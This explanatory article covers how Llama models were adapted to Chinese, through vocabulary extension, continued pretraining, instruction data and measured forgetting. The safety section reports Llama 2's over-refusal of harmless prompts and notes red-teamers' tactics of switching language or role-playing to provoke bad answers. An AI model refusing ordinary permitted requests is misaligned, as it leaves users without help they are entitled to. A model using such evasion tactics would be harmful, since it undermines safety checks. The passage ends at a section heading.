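# Chinese-language instruction-tuned Llama models and the alignment of open models outside English

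## What are Llama models, and why were they adapted to Chinese?

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta released between February 2023 and April 2025. The models are open-weight, which means outsiders can download the trained parameters, run them and train them further, subject to a licence. Meta trained them mostly on English text. Since the spring of 2023, developers have trained them further in Chinese, and later in many other languages, to make assistants that read, write and follow instructions in those languages.

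Meta had also trained its chat models, mostly in English, to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. This is part of alignment, which means making a model do what its users and developers intend, including refusing harmful requests. Two alignment questions are whether this behaviour carries over to a language Meta never prepared the models for and whether it survives retraining by someone else.

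### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each token that could come next in a text. A token can be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A model labelled "7B" has about seven billion parameters.

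Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The developer runs the model over web pages, books and code, and adjusts the weights to make this sum small:

$$-\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the *i*-th token and $p$ is the probability the model gave it, given the tokens before it. The sum grows whenever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Training with this formula produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, an account of one of the first Chinese versions of Llama, Cui, Yang and Yao (2023) explain that base models follow instructions badly because this formula doesn't reward it.

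Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), addresses that. The developer collects instructions paired with good answers and trains the model on them with almost the same formula, except that the sum runs only over the tokens of the answer. The model therefore learns to produce answers rather than imitate the people asking.

Preference training usually follows. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer trains the model to give answers more like those they picked. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate "reward model" to predict people's choices, then trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

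*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the full training sequence for Llama 2-Chat, the first chat model in the Llama family. Its tuning data included more than a million new human-annotated examples. For safety, annotators wrote a few thousand example answers to dangerous prompts, and Meta then relied on preference training. In one example, an early version with only instruction tuning was asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars and wrote one about a robbery abroad, with blanks for the names, while the final version refused.

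For a chat model, then, alignment comes down to a few behaviours that a tester can check:

- it follows the instruction;
- it answers in the user's language;
- it declines harmful requests;
- it does not decline harmless ones.

Helpfulness and safety conflict with each other. Touvron and colleagues tested this by training six versions of Llama 2 on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, safety scores rose steeply and average helpfulness held steady, but the models also refused more harmless prompts. Meta calls these false refusals, and others call them over-refusal. Even with all the safety data, the model refused only about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests, but it refused far more often on a set of 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas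 Crack".

Meta's own reward models produced the safety and helpfulness scores, and Touvron and colleagues state that testing had been in English. The safety work included other languages as a form of attack. Annotators trying to provoke bad answers could switch to another language, misspell words or set up a role play.

Later generations moved towards fewer refusals. Meta (2024) reported substantially lower false-refusal rates when it launched Llama 3, and its model card *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025) describes further efforts to reduce refusals and the removal of "preachy" language. The card also suggests a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation. The prompt tells the model not to refuse prompts about political and social issues, and to respond in the user's language unless asked otherwise. It also lists twelve languages the model speaks, which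 do not include Chinese.

### The Llama generations

| Generation | Released | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Official languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | 1.0 to 1.4 trillion | No list; mostly English data |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 2 trillion | English |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8B, 70B | Over 15 trillion | Primarily English |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | About 15 trillion | English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai |
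| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Scout 109B, Maverick 400B | About 40 trillion (Scout), 22 trillion (Maverick) | The Llama 3.1 eight plus Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog, Vietnamese |

Llama 3.2 and 3.3 kept Llama 3.1's list of eight supported languages. The Llama 4 models are "mixtures of experts", meaning that only part of the network, 17 billion parameters in both models, processes each token.

The model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* omits Chinese from its list of eight supported languages, and the Llama 4 card omits it from its list of twelve. The models may still have been trained on Chinese text, since both cards mention a broader collection of training languages, which Meta puts at 200 for Llama 4. The lists include only the languages in which Meta vouches for the models' output. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on Llama 3, states in a footnote that the model "has not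 been optimized or safety tuned" for languages off the list. Developers may still fine-tune for those languages, but Meta's terms make them responsible for doing it safely.

Llama models perform worse in other languages than in English, even in languages that Meta officially supports. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, Meta reports that the 8B chat model scores 69.4 percent in English, about 62 percent in Spanish and Portuguese, and about 50 percent in Hindi and Thai. The gap is smaller for the 405B model, which scores 87.3 percent in English and 78.2 percent in Thai.

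Meta made some effort to broaden the data for Llama 3, drawing over 5 percent of its pretraining text from more than 30 languages other than English. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), which uses a model's vocabulary to infer what text the vocabulary was built from, estimates that 48.5 percent of the text used for the entries Meta added for Llama 3 was not English. This estimate concerns only the vocabulary, so it is better evidence of Meta's aims than of what the model learned.

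English also dominates open models from developers other than Meta. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) has open-weight models generate random text and uses the mix of languages in that text to estimate the mix in their training data. By this measure, the widely used models lean strongly towards English. The method is indirect, but it can be checked against Llama 2, one of the few models with a published language breakdown. The estimated ranking of languages correlated with the published one at 0.77 for the 7B model and 0.80 for the 13B (1 would be perfect agreement).

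Llama 4 remains the newest Llama on Meta's developer site. The menu on Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page now lists the Llama models below a newer family called Muse, and at least two Muse models have downloadable weights. Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters and fits on a single consumer graphics card. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that it is available under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence. Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Its licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta also says there that it did extra safety training because open weights call for it, but it doesn't name any supported languages.

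Meta still releases open weights, on looser terms for the small model than for the large one, but it no longer leads the field. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some margin. He adds that without it and one other new American release, more than twenty open-weight models from Chinese companies would outrank the best Western one. Chinese-language projects built on Meta's Llama models in 2023, but many adaptation projects have since moved to Chinese-made base models.

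### Why Chinese came first

Before the first LLaMA, research groups without large budgets had few good models to build on. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported that its 13B model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters, and that it ran on a single graphics processor. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, but Meta released LLaMA's to researchers and, five months later, opened Llama 2 to commercial use.

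Other open models existed, including GLM, a Chinese-English model from Tsinghua University. Touvron and colleagues judged none of them competitive with the best closed models of the time, and this comparison made LLaMA the obvious model to try. But they were promoting their own release and their benchmarks were in English, so the comparison was weak evidence of which model would make the better Chinese assistant.

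The first Llama model was poor at Chinese because none of its training data was chosen to supply the language. Two thirds of the data was web text from which Touvron and colleagues had filtered out non-English pages, and the Wikipedia portion covered twenty languages, all written in Latin or Cyrillic script. Cui and colleagues found that the model could understand some basic Chinese but had little ability to write it.

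Llama 2 barely changed this. By Meta's count, 89.70 percent of its pretraining documents were English and 0.13 percent were Chinese. Spanish and Russian had the same share as Chinese, and no identified language besides English reached 0.2 percent, so the small share of data cannot fully explain why Chinese needed so much adaptation. The difference in script is probably much of the remaining reason. Spanish shares an alphabet and many word fragments with English, whereas Llama's vocabulary had only a few hundred Chinese tokens, so its tokenizer split other Chinese characters into bytes.

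The remaining reason to adapt Llama was the cost of training a model from scratch. Training the 65B LLaMA took 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 processors about 21 days. Cui and colleagues had at most 48 slower processors, and even with 48 A100s the same run would have taken almost two and a half years. They considered retraining all the weights too expensive for most laboratories as well, so they used LoRA, a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They also hoped that others would copy the approach for their own languages, and many did.

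### The Chinese family tree

The main Chinese adaptations, in rough order of appearance, are these:

- BELLE (from March 2023): a project of the Chinese property company Beike that tuned several open models, Llama among them, on Chinese instructions.
- Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca (from March 2023): the project of Cui and colleagues, with a base model called Chinese LLaMA and an instruction-following one called Chinese Alpaca, after Stanford University's English-language Alpaca.
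- Open Chinese LLaMA (2023): a 7B base model that the Chinese research group OpenLMLab trained further on Chinese text.
- Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca-2 (July 2023): the successor built on Llama 2.
- Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca-3 (April 2024): the successor built on Llama 3.
- Llama3-Chinese-Chat (April 2024): a Chinese-English chat model by Shenzhi Wang, Yaowei Zheng and collaborators, made by preference training on Meta's own 8B chat model.
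- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama (January 2025): 8B and 70B Llama models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on answers written by its much larger reasoning model, R1.

The last entry is less closely related to the others, because DeepSeek wanted to transfer reasoning skill rather than teach Llama Chinese. It is still an American model that a Chinese developer retrained on a Chinese model's output.

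These projects also started from different kinds of Meta models. Meta released the first LLaMA only as a base model, without safety training, so any refusals in the early 2023 adaptations came from the instruction data their developers chose. Llama3-Chinese-Chat started from a model that already declined harmful requests in English. Of the two DeepSeek models, the 8B version started from a base model and the 70B version from a chat model.

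## How is a Llama model taught to read and write Chinese?

Before instruction tuning, developers usually add tokens for Chinese characters and words to the model's vocabulary, then run more next-token training on Chinese text, which is called continued pretraining. Cui and colleagues published this two-step method in 2023. Continued pretraining is still standard. Extending the vocabulary makes a model faster and cheaper to use in Chinese, but most later tests found that it did not improve the answers, and some found that it made them worse.

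### Building a Chinese vocabulary

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens drawn from a fixed list, called its vocabulary. Developers usually build this list with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single characters or bytes, then repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text and adds the result to the list, until the list reaches a set size. Common words in the sample end up as single tokens. LLaMA's list has 32,000 tokens, few of them Chinese.

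Llama's tokenizer splits Chinese characters that are missing from its vocabulary into bytes, usually three per character, so Chinese text takes more tokens. Cui and colleagues add that these byte tokens make Chinese harder for the model to learn, because the same tokens appear in unrelated characters and in other languages, so none of them has a particular meaning.

Their example is the sentence 人工智能是计算机科学、心理学、哲学等学科融合的交叉学科。 It says that artificial intelligence is an interdisciplinary subject drawing on computer science, psychology, philosophy and other fields. It has 28 characters, counting punctuation, and LLaMA's tokenizer turned it into 35 tokens:

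- 25 characters were in the vocabulary and took one token each;
- three characters (哲, 融 and 叉) were missing and took three byte tokens each, which makes nine;
- the tokenizer added one token to mark the start of the text.

The extended tokenizer needed only 16 tokens. It has a single token for 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"), which used to take four, and one for 心理学 ("psychology"), which used to take three. Most of the saving comes from whole words like these. Adding only the three missing characters would have saved six tokens. The new vocabulary saves another 13 by joining characters that LLaMA already had.

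To build this tokenizer, Cui and colleagues trained a Chinese tokenizer with 20,000 tokens, using Google's SentencePiece program. They then merged its vocabulary with LLaMA's and dropped the duplicates. LLaMA already had 2,047 of the 20,000 tokens, so the merged vocabulary had 49,953.

The BELLE project did the same on a larger scale. In *Towards Better Instruction Following Language Models for Chinese*, Ji, Gong and colleagues (2023) trained a 50,000-token tokenizer on 12 million lines of Chinese and merged it with LLaMA's to get 79,458 tokens. On 5,000 lines of Chinese text, the average line shrank from 733 tokens to 291, a cut of 60 percent. Cui and Yao (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation*, measured a smaller saving for Chinese-LLaMA-2, whose vocabulary has 55,296 tokens. Its tokenizer encoded the Chinese Wikipedia in 803 million tokens, 44 percent fewer than the 1.43 billion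 the original Llama 2 tokenizer needed. The two projects measured different texts, so the gap between 60 and 44 percent is weak evidence of which vocabulary is better.

A language model writes one token at a time, so halving the number of tokens in a Chinese text lets the model write it roughly twice as fast. It also doubles the amount of Chinese that fits into the model's context, the stretch of text it can take into account at once.

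### Continued pretraining with LoRA

A model can't use a new token until it has learned what the token means. The model stores one row of numbers for each token in an embedding matrix and looks up that row whenever the token appears in the input. In the 7B model, each row has 4,096 numbers. A second matrix, called the output matrix or "language model head", also has one row per token and is used to score each possible next token. Cui and colleagues enlarged both matrices from 32,000 rows to 49,953, adding the new rows at the end so that the existing rows kept their positions and values.

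They then trained the models on Chinese text with the next-token loss that Meta had used for pretraining. They trained the basic models on 20 GB of general Chinese text, which they had already used for earlier Chinese language models. For the "Plus" models, they added web pages and encyclopedia articles, bringing the total to 120 GB. Each model's training made one pass through its text, in pieces of 512 tokens.

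For most of the network the team used LoRA, which pairs a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with two thin trainable ones, $A$ and $B$:

$$h = W_0x + BAx, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

The input $x$ has $k$ numbers, the output $h$ has $d$, and the developer sets the rank $r$ to a small number, in this case 8. A typical matrix in the 7B model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. The two LoRA matrices beside it have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights, 0.4 percent as many.

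It is therefore surprising at first that Cui and colleagues list about 6 percent of the 7B model as trainable. The explanation is that they did not use LoRA on the embedding and output matrices but trained both in full. For the Plus version of the 7B model, the sum works out like this:

| Part that was trained | Parameters | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and output matrices (2 × 49,953 × 4,096) | 409.2 million | 5.93% |
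| LoRA matrices in all 32 layers | 20.0 million | 0.29% |
| Total | 429.2 million | 6.22% |

About 95 percent of the parameters the team trained were for the vocabulary. These included the rows for the original tokens as well as the new ones, so the representations of English tokens could drift even though LoRA limited changes to the rest of the network.

The team trained the basic 7B model in two stages. They first trained only the embedding matrix, 2.97 percent of the parameters, to give the new tokens sensible values before changing other weights. In the second stage, they also trained LoRA weights and the output matrix. They dropped the first stage for all the other models because it had proved less efficient in early trials.

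### What the Chinese text added

The team tested the resulting models on C-Eval, a Chinese exam of nearly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. The table gives test scores in percent, first without worked examples in the prompt and then with five.

| Size | Original LLaMA | Chinese LLaMA, 20 GB | Chinese LLaMA Plus, 120 GB | Chinese Alpaca | Chinese Alpaca Plus |
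|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 26.7 / 27.8 | 27.1 / 27.2 | 26.8 / 28.4 | 30.7 / 29.2 | 36.4 / 32.3 |
| 13B | 28.5 / 29.6 | 29.2 / 33.7 | 27.8 / 33.3 | 36.7 / 34.5 | 41.5 / 39.9 |
| 33B | 32.4 / 36.0 | 34.6 / 39.5 | – | 41.6 / 40.4 | – |

Continued pretraining alone raised scores only a little. The 7B model still scored close to chance after training on 120 GB of Chinese text. The two larger models gained about four points when given worked examples, and much less without them. The Alpaca models, which were also instruction-tuned, scored clearly higher.

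Some of that second gain comes from practice at answering questions. Instruction tuning provides that practice, so a base model is at a disadvantage when it gets a question without examples. When each 13B model gets the prompt that suits it better, Chinese Alpaca scores three points higher than Chinese LLaMA (36.7 against 33.7), compared with seven and a half points higher when neither gets examples. Prompt format can affect these scores as much as training does. C-Eval's organisers had scored the same 13B Alpaca at 30.9 with their own script.

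By the same comparison, the Plus models gained about eight points from instruction tuning. Cui and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning lets a model use the extra Chinese text. That may be right, but the experiment cannot isolate this effect, because the Plus models also had more instruction data, with an emphasis on science subjects that C-Eval tests, and LoRA matrices with eight times the rank.

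Later work supports the view that Chinese text on this scale teaches a model the language more than facts. In *LLaMA Beyond English*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared three 7B models: the original LLaMA, Chinese LLaMA Plus with about 30 billion tokens of Chinese pretraining, and Open Chinese LLaMA with 100 billion tokens, some of them English and code. The three did about equally well on C-Eval and two other exam collections. Two models with no added Chinese training beat Open Chinese LLaMA on C-Eval, even though they wrote Chinese badly. These were the original LLaMA 13B, which is larger, and Llama 2 7B, which Meta had trained on more text.

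### Does a larger vocabulary improve the answers?

Zhao and colleagues also questioned whether Llama's vocabulary should be extended for Chinese. They trained the original LLaMA 7B, with its vocabulary unchanged, on a million Chinese samples, about 0.5 billion tokens. They then tuned this model and several others on 1,000, 5,000 or 950,000 of BELLE's Chinese instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers to 453 tasks from 0 to 3 on five qualities, including accuracy and fluency. Zhao and colleagues report that their model significantly outperformed Chinese LLaMA with all three amounts of instruction data, although Chinese LLaMA had been trained on 60 times as much Chinese text. They conclude that extending the vocabulary is a poor choice unless the model is trained on far more than tens of billions of tokens.

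| Model before instruction tuning | Chinese pretraining (tokens) | Score after 1,000 instructions | Score after 950,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | None | 1.224 | 2.379 |
| LLaMA, original vocabulary | 0.5 billion | 1.562 | 2.399 |
| LLaMA, extended vocabulary | 0.5 billion | – | 2.279 |
| Chinese LLaMA Plus (extended) | 30 billion | 1.244 | 2.406 |
| Open Chinese LLaMA | 100 billion, partly English and code | 2.108 | 2.464 |

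Their own results do not support the claim for the largest tuning set. After 950,000 instructions, Chinese LLaMA scored 2.406 and their model 2.399, which is a tie. Their model does lead with the small sets. With 1,000 instructions, Chinese LLaMA was hardly better than a LLaMA with no Chinese pretraining. With 5,000 it was also well behind their model, although the printed averages for that setting (1.623 against 1.432) do not match the underlying scores, which average 1.557 and 1.319.

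The models in the second and third rows of the table had the same Chinese text and instructions and differed only in vocabulary, which makes them the more informative comparison. The one with the extended vocabulary scored 0.12 lower. It also scored below the LLaMA with no Chinese pretraining, which suggests that half a billion tokens was too little for the model to learn what its new tokens meant. Chinese LLaMA had enough training to make up the loss, but it gained nothing beyond that. Extending the vocabulary looks worse in the Llama 2 versions. Chinese LLaMA 2, also with 30 billion tokens, scored 2.360 after 950,000 instructions, while plain Llama 2 scored 2.448.

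A possible reason, which Zhao and colleagues suspect but did not test directly, is that new tokens break links LLaMA had already formed between words with the same meaning in different languages. They see a sign of these links in the roughly 2 to 5 percent of answers where their tuned models switched language in the middle of a sentence and still made sense.

In BELLE, LLaMA scored slightly higher with an extended vocabulary than without one, which seems to support the opposite conclusion, but Ji and colleagues attribute the gain to additional training on Chinese text. They tuned both models on the same instructions, and ChatGPT, as the judge, gave the extended model 0.670 and the other 0.652 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the extended model had also trained on 3.4 billion words of Chinese.

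The cleanest test came from two members of the original Chinese LLaMA team. Cui and Yao adapted Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, to Chinese twice with the same data and settings, once with its own 32,000 tokens and once with 55,296. They gave each new token the average of the rows for the pieces it replaced, which worked better than random values. The larger vocabulary cut the length of the Chinese Wikipedia by a third, and it lowered every exam score:

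| Model | C-Eval | CMMLU (Chinese) | MMLU (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, original vocabulary | 54.2 | 51.0 | 67.1 |
| Base, extended vocabulary | 48.9 | 46.5 | 65.8 |
| Instruction-tuned, original vocabulary | 55.0 | 53.0 | 69.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, extended vocabulary | 52.5 | 51.7 | 68.6 |

Instruction tuning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Cui and Yao's group had made vocabulary extension popular, but stopped using it within a year and released its main Chinese Mixtral models with the original vocabulary. However, their continued pretraining covered only about 7 billion tokens, and a longer run might have recovered more.

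A narrower experiment found that adding Chinese tokens neither helped nor hurt. *Code-Based English Models Surprising Performance on Chinese QA Pair Extraction Task* (2024) describes adding 8,076 of them to Code Llama 7B, Meta's programming model, to extract question-answer pairs from Chinese documents. Human raters could not tell the results with the added tokens from the results without them.

On this evidence, the reason to extend Llama's vocabulary in 2023 was to make Chinese text cheaper to generate. A company serving millions of Chinese users may well accept a slightly weaker model that generates text nearly twice as fast, but someone who wants the best answers from a small training budget is better off keeping the original vocabulary.

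### What happens to the model's English

Training on Chinese can damage the model's existing English, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One way to measure this is perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

Zhao and colleagues measured perplexity on 200,000 Chinese and 200,000 English samples as they trained LLaMA on Chinese alone. Chinese perplexity fell steadily, from 10.2 to 5.2 after a million training samples. English perplexity rose from 14.7 to 15.6 after 10,000 samples, to 29.6 after 100,000 and to 198.8 after a million, so by this measure half a billion tokens of Chinese was enough to ruin the model's English.

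Chinese Mixtral held up better on most English tests. After 7 billion tokens of Chinese, its MMLU score on a public leaderboard was 70.4, against 71.9 for the original. But its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, dropped from 57.6 to zero. Cui and Yao traced this to format, because the model had stopped writing the marker that the test uses to find the answer. Instruction tuning brought the score back to 55.7, so the model had lost a habit of formatting its answers rather than the ability to solve the problems. Safety behaviour is also partly a habit of answering in a certain way, which is one reason to check for it separately after this kind of training.

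LoRA may have limited the harm to Mixtral, since it keeps most of the original weights frozen. Multiple-choice exams are also bad at detecting this sort of damage, because picking one of four options requires much less than writing a coherent page. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Liquid AI enlarged the vocabulary of one of its own models and continued training it on a poorly balanced mix of languages. The model scored 64.9 on MMLU, slightly better than with a good mix, but its score on a set of English mathematics problems was 27.0 instead of 61.8, and it often got stuck repeating itself.

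The usual way to keep a model from forgetting English is to include some English in the training data. Open Chinese LLaMA, which was trained on Chinese mixed with English and code, reached a perplexity of 3.9 on Chinese, while its English perplexity stayed at 15.0, close to the original LLaMA's.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective and Efficient Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3 8B on 100 billion tokens, using four parts English to one part Chinese for most of the run. They ordered the Chinese text from easiest to hardest for the model, because early trials suggested that this reduced forgetting. The C-Eval score rose by 8.8 points and the CMMLU score by 6.3, and they report no loss on English benchmarks. These gains are much larger than those Cui and colleagues saw from continued pretraining, though the run was also several times longer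 and included synthetic exam-style science questions. Programming ability fell sharply in early trials, so the team also added synthetic coding problems and solutions.

Mixing English into the training data does not fully protect a model's English. Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on equal amounts of Estonian and English. Its English scores held steady on two tests but fell from 74.2 to 64.7 percent on Belebele, a reading test. Using more English does not always help either. A mostly English mix did badly in Liquid AI's trial but worked well for Chen and colleagues, so the right proportion seems to depend on the model and on what else has changed in it.

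### Llama 3 and newer ways to change a vocabulary

Llama 3 weakened the case for a separate Chinese vocabulary. Its tokenizer has 128,000 tokens, four times as many as Llama 2's, including 28,000 for languages other than English, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). Because the vocabulary already includes more Chinese, adding Chinese tokens helps less, but each added token still brings an untrained embedding. The Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca team kept Meta's vocabulary when it moved to Llama 3.

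Enlarging the vocabulary helps less when the tokenizer already covers a language well, as Liquid AI's measurements show. Doubling its model's vocabulary from about 65,000 to 128,000 tokens shortened Chinese text, which the model already handled efficiently, by a factor of only 1.09. Each token also took longer to generate, because the model has to read its whole output matrix for every token and the larger vocabulary made that matrix bigger. Smith and colleagues estimate that the two effects cancel out for Chinese on laptops and phones. Thai, which the old tokenizer had split into tiny pieces, took a quarter as many tokens and was about 3.6 times faster to generate.

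Recent models vary in how well they handle Chinese. OLMo 3 7B, an open American model, needs 1.87 tokens of Chinese for each token of the same text in English. In *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment*, Soegeng, Qorib and colleagues (2026) reduced this to 1.08 by adding tokens for Chinese and nine other languages. They then trained models with and without the new tokens on the same translated sentence pairs, with mixed results for Chinese. When the new tokens were given the usual averaged starting values, question answering rose from 21.6 to 32.2 percent, reading comprehension fell from 54.8 to 51.6, and general knowledge and translation barely changed.

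Much of the recent research tries to make extension less harmful by studying how to choose the new tokens, what initial values to give them, and which weights to train first.

Purason and colleagues found a flaw in the merging method that Cui and colleagues used. A BPE tokenizer applies its merges in a fixed order. If it already builds "information" from "inform" and "ation", adding "infor" and "mation" achieves nothing, because the tokenizer never reaches them. When Purason and colleagues merged separately trained vocabularies into Llama 2's for 70 languages, between 4 and 8 percent of the added tokens were unreachable. They instead continued running the BPE algorithm from where the original tokenizer stopped, so that every new token was built from existing ones. For languages in Latin and Cyrillic script, this shortened text by several percent more than merging did. For Chinese characters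 the two methods did equally well, so the 2023 Chinese vocabularies probably lost little through this flaw.

The same team tested whether a better tokenizer leads to a better model by replacing 16,000 little-used tokens in Llama 3.2 with Estonian ones. Training took 26 percent less time because the same text came to fewer tokens, but the model's quality did not clearly improve. The 3B model was slightly worse at translating into Estonian than it was with Meta's tokenizer. These results match the pattern in Chinese, but come from a newer Llama and a more careful method.

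The starting values matter because a new token gets far less training than an old one. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026) notes that a widely used software library gives new tokens random values around the average of all existing tokens, and that this choice gets little attention in most adaptation projects. The common improvement is to start each new token at the average of the older tokens it replaces. Soegeng and colleagues go further by pairing each new word with its English translation and making the two share 87.5 percent of their numbers permanently. The new word then starts with most of its meaning in place and adds only an eighth as many parameters.

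Tying a Chinese word to one English word might erase its other meanings. 加油, for example, can mean "refuel" or "cheer". But in a test on 324 ambiguous Chinese words, the method picked the right translation 53.7 percent of the time, against 45.5 percent for a model with the original vocabulary. It also had the highest score on Chinese question answering, at 38.3 percent. On Chinese reading comprehension, it scored 48.6 percent, below the 54.8 percent of the model with the original vocabulary. If broken links between languages were the whole problem, as Zhao and colleagues suspected, a method that builds in those links should not do worse on reading comprehension.

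Smith and colleagues return to the staged approach that Cui and colleagues had tried and dropped, but in the first stage they train only the new rows and keep the old ones frozen. When they also trained the old rows, with the rest of the network still frozen, the MMLU score did not change but a programming score fell from 43.9 to 1.8. The first stage for Chinese LLaMA 7B also trained the old rows, but the damage may have been much smaller because LLaMA has separate embedding and output matrices, whereas Liquid AI's model uses one matrix for both.

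After training the new rows, Smith and colleagues trained the whole model. On average, it then performed at or above its original level, both in the languages it already handled and in the new ones, so vocabulary extension can work without a loss of quality. But this took 600 billion tokens for the new rows and another 400 billion for the full model, over 30 times as much text as was used to train Chinese LLaMA Plus. They accept that the extra training may explain the improvement over the starting point.

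Some researchers replace the tokenizer. *TokAlign++* (2026) matches the tokens of a new vocabulary to those of the old one, so that the new tokens start with useful values from the old ones. Pythia models, a family of open research models, recovered an average of 98.6 percent of their performance after 1,000 training steps with a new tokenizer. The method also works on Llama 3, but preserving that model's knowledge is harder because Meta has not published the training data.

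*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) advises that reusing the original tokenizer is often a sensible default for a language that the existing vocabulary handles reasonably well, provided the developer has checked the fit. Chinese on Llama 3 is a good candidate for reuse. The case for extending the vocabulary is now strongest for languages that the big developers largely left out. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation project covering 1,600 languages, doubled Llama 3's vocabulary to 256,000 tokens, and the average sentence across 212 test languages fell from 80.7 tokens to 44.8.

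## What instruction data are used, and what does the model learn from them?

Once a model can write Chinese, instruction tuning teaches it to answer requests. Much of the Chinese instruction data of 2023 came from OpenAI's models, either directly or through translation. Models trained on it quickly picked up ChatGPT's layout, tone and refusals, but much less of its knowledge.

### The loss and the prompt template

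Cui and colleagues trained Chinese Alpaca with the pretraining loss, restricted to the tokens of the answer:

$$-\sum_{i \in \text{answer}} \log p(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose the instruction data include the question "How strongly does gravity pull on a one-kilogram object?" with the answer "9.8 newtons." Training makes the model more likely to give that answer to that question. The training formula doesn't measure whether an answer is true or safe, so the model learns wrong answers the same way it learns right ones.

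Each instruction is placed in a fixed template that marks where the request ends and the answer begins. Chinese Alpaca uses the template from Stanford's Alpaca, in which an English sentence introduces the instruction, and the instruction and answer appear under separate headings. People must use the same template when they prompt the model. The template's language has a small effect. In *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that a Chinese template raised LLaMA's score on a Chinese instruction test from 43.7 to 45.1 out of 100, but lowered the score of Bloom, an open multilingual model trained on far more Chinese, from 58.1 to 57.2.

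### Where the instructions and answers come from

Developers have five main sources of Chinese instruction data. The sample items below are ones that Si and colleagues printed.

| Source | Example collection | Items | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Translated part of COIG | 66,000 | Put the steps of a recipe in order. The first step heats the oven to 375 degrees Fahrenheit. |
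| Answers generated by a model | BELLE | 1.54 million | Write a five-paragraph essay on whether AI will replace human workers. |
| Shared user chats | ShareGPT, Chinese part | 158,000 | Run a text adventure set in the user's own room, with a cat called Honey. |
| Converted language tasks | pCLUE | 1.2 million | Does one sentence make another certain, possible or impossible? The whole answer is "impossible". |
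| Text by Chinese speakers | Exam part of COIG | 64,000 | Correct three faulty sentences about an opera lover. The answer explains each error. |

The first two sources overlap. Stanford researchers made Alpaca with a method called Self-Instruct. They gave an OpenAI model 175 sample tasks and had it write similar ones, with answers, until they had 52,000. One Chinese version directly translates these tasks and answers. In another, usually called Alpaca-GPT4, ChatGPT translated the tasks and GPT-4 wrote new answers in Chinese.

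BELLE's developers used OpenAI's models to generate both the instructions and the responses in Chinese. When Ji and colleagues asked ChatGPT for whole conversations, the results were repeatedly about weather reports and airline tickets, so they supplied the first exchange of each conversation to set the topic. After removing duplicates and filtering for quality, they kept 500,000 of 2.3 million items for their experiments.

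Text from Chinese speakers takes more work to collect. *COIG-CQIA* (Liang, Bai et al., 2024) contains about 45,000 items from 18 sources, including forums, encyclopedias and exams. The items from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, were selected from 10 million entries. Requiring more than 50 upvotes left 2 million, and a filter for sensitive or harmful keywords left 100,000. GPT-4 graded these from 1 to 10, and about 8,000 scored above 8. Human reviewers chose the final 5,600.

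Cui and colleagues tuned the basic 7B Chinese Alpaca model on 2 million items, including 550,000 translation pairs, 250,000 pCLUE items and 100,000 Alpaca items, half in English and half in Chinese. They collected the remaining items, about 1.1 million, from ChatGPT by specifying only a subject and a type of instruction. The other Chinese Alpaca models used 3 to 4.3 million items.

### BELLE's comparison of training data

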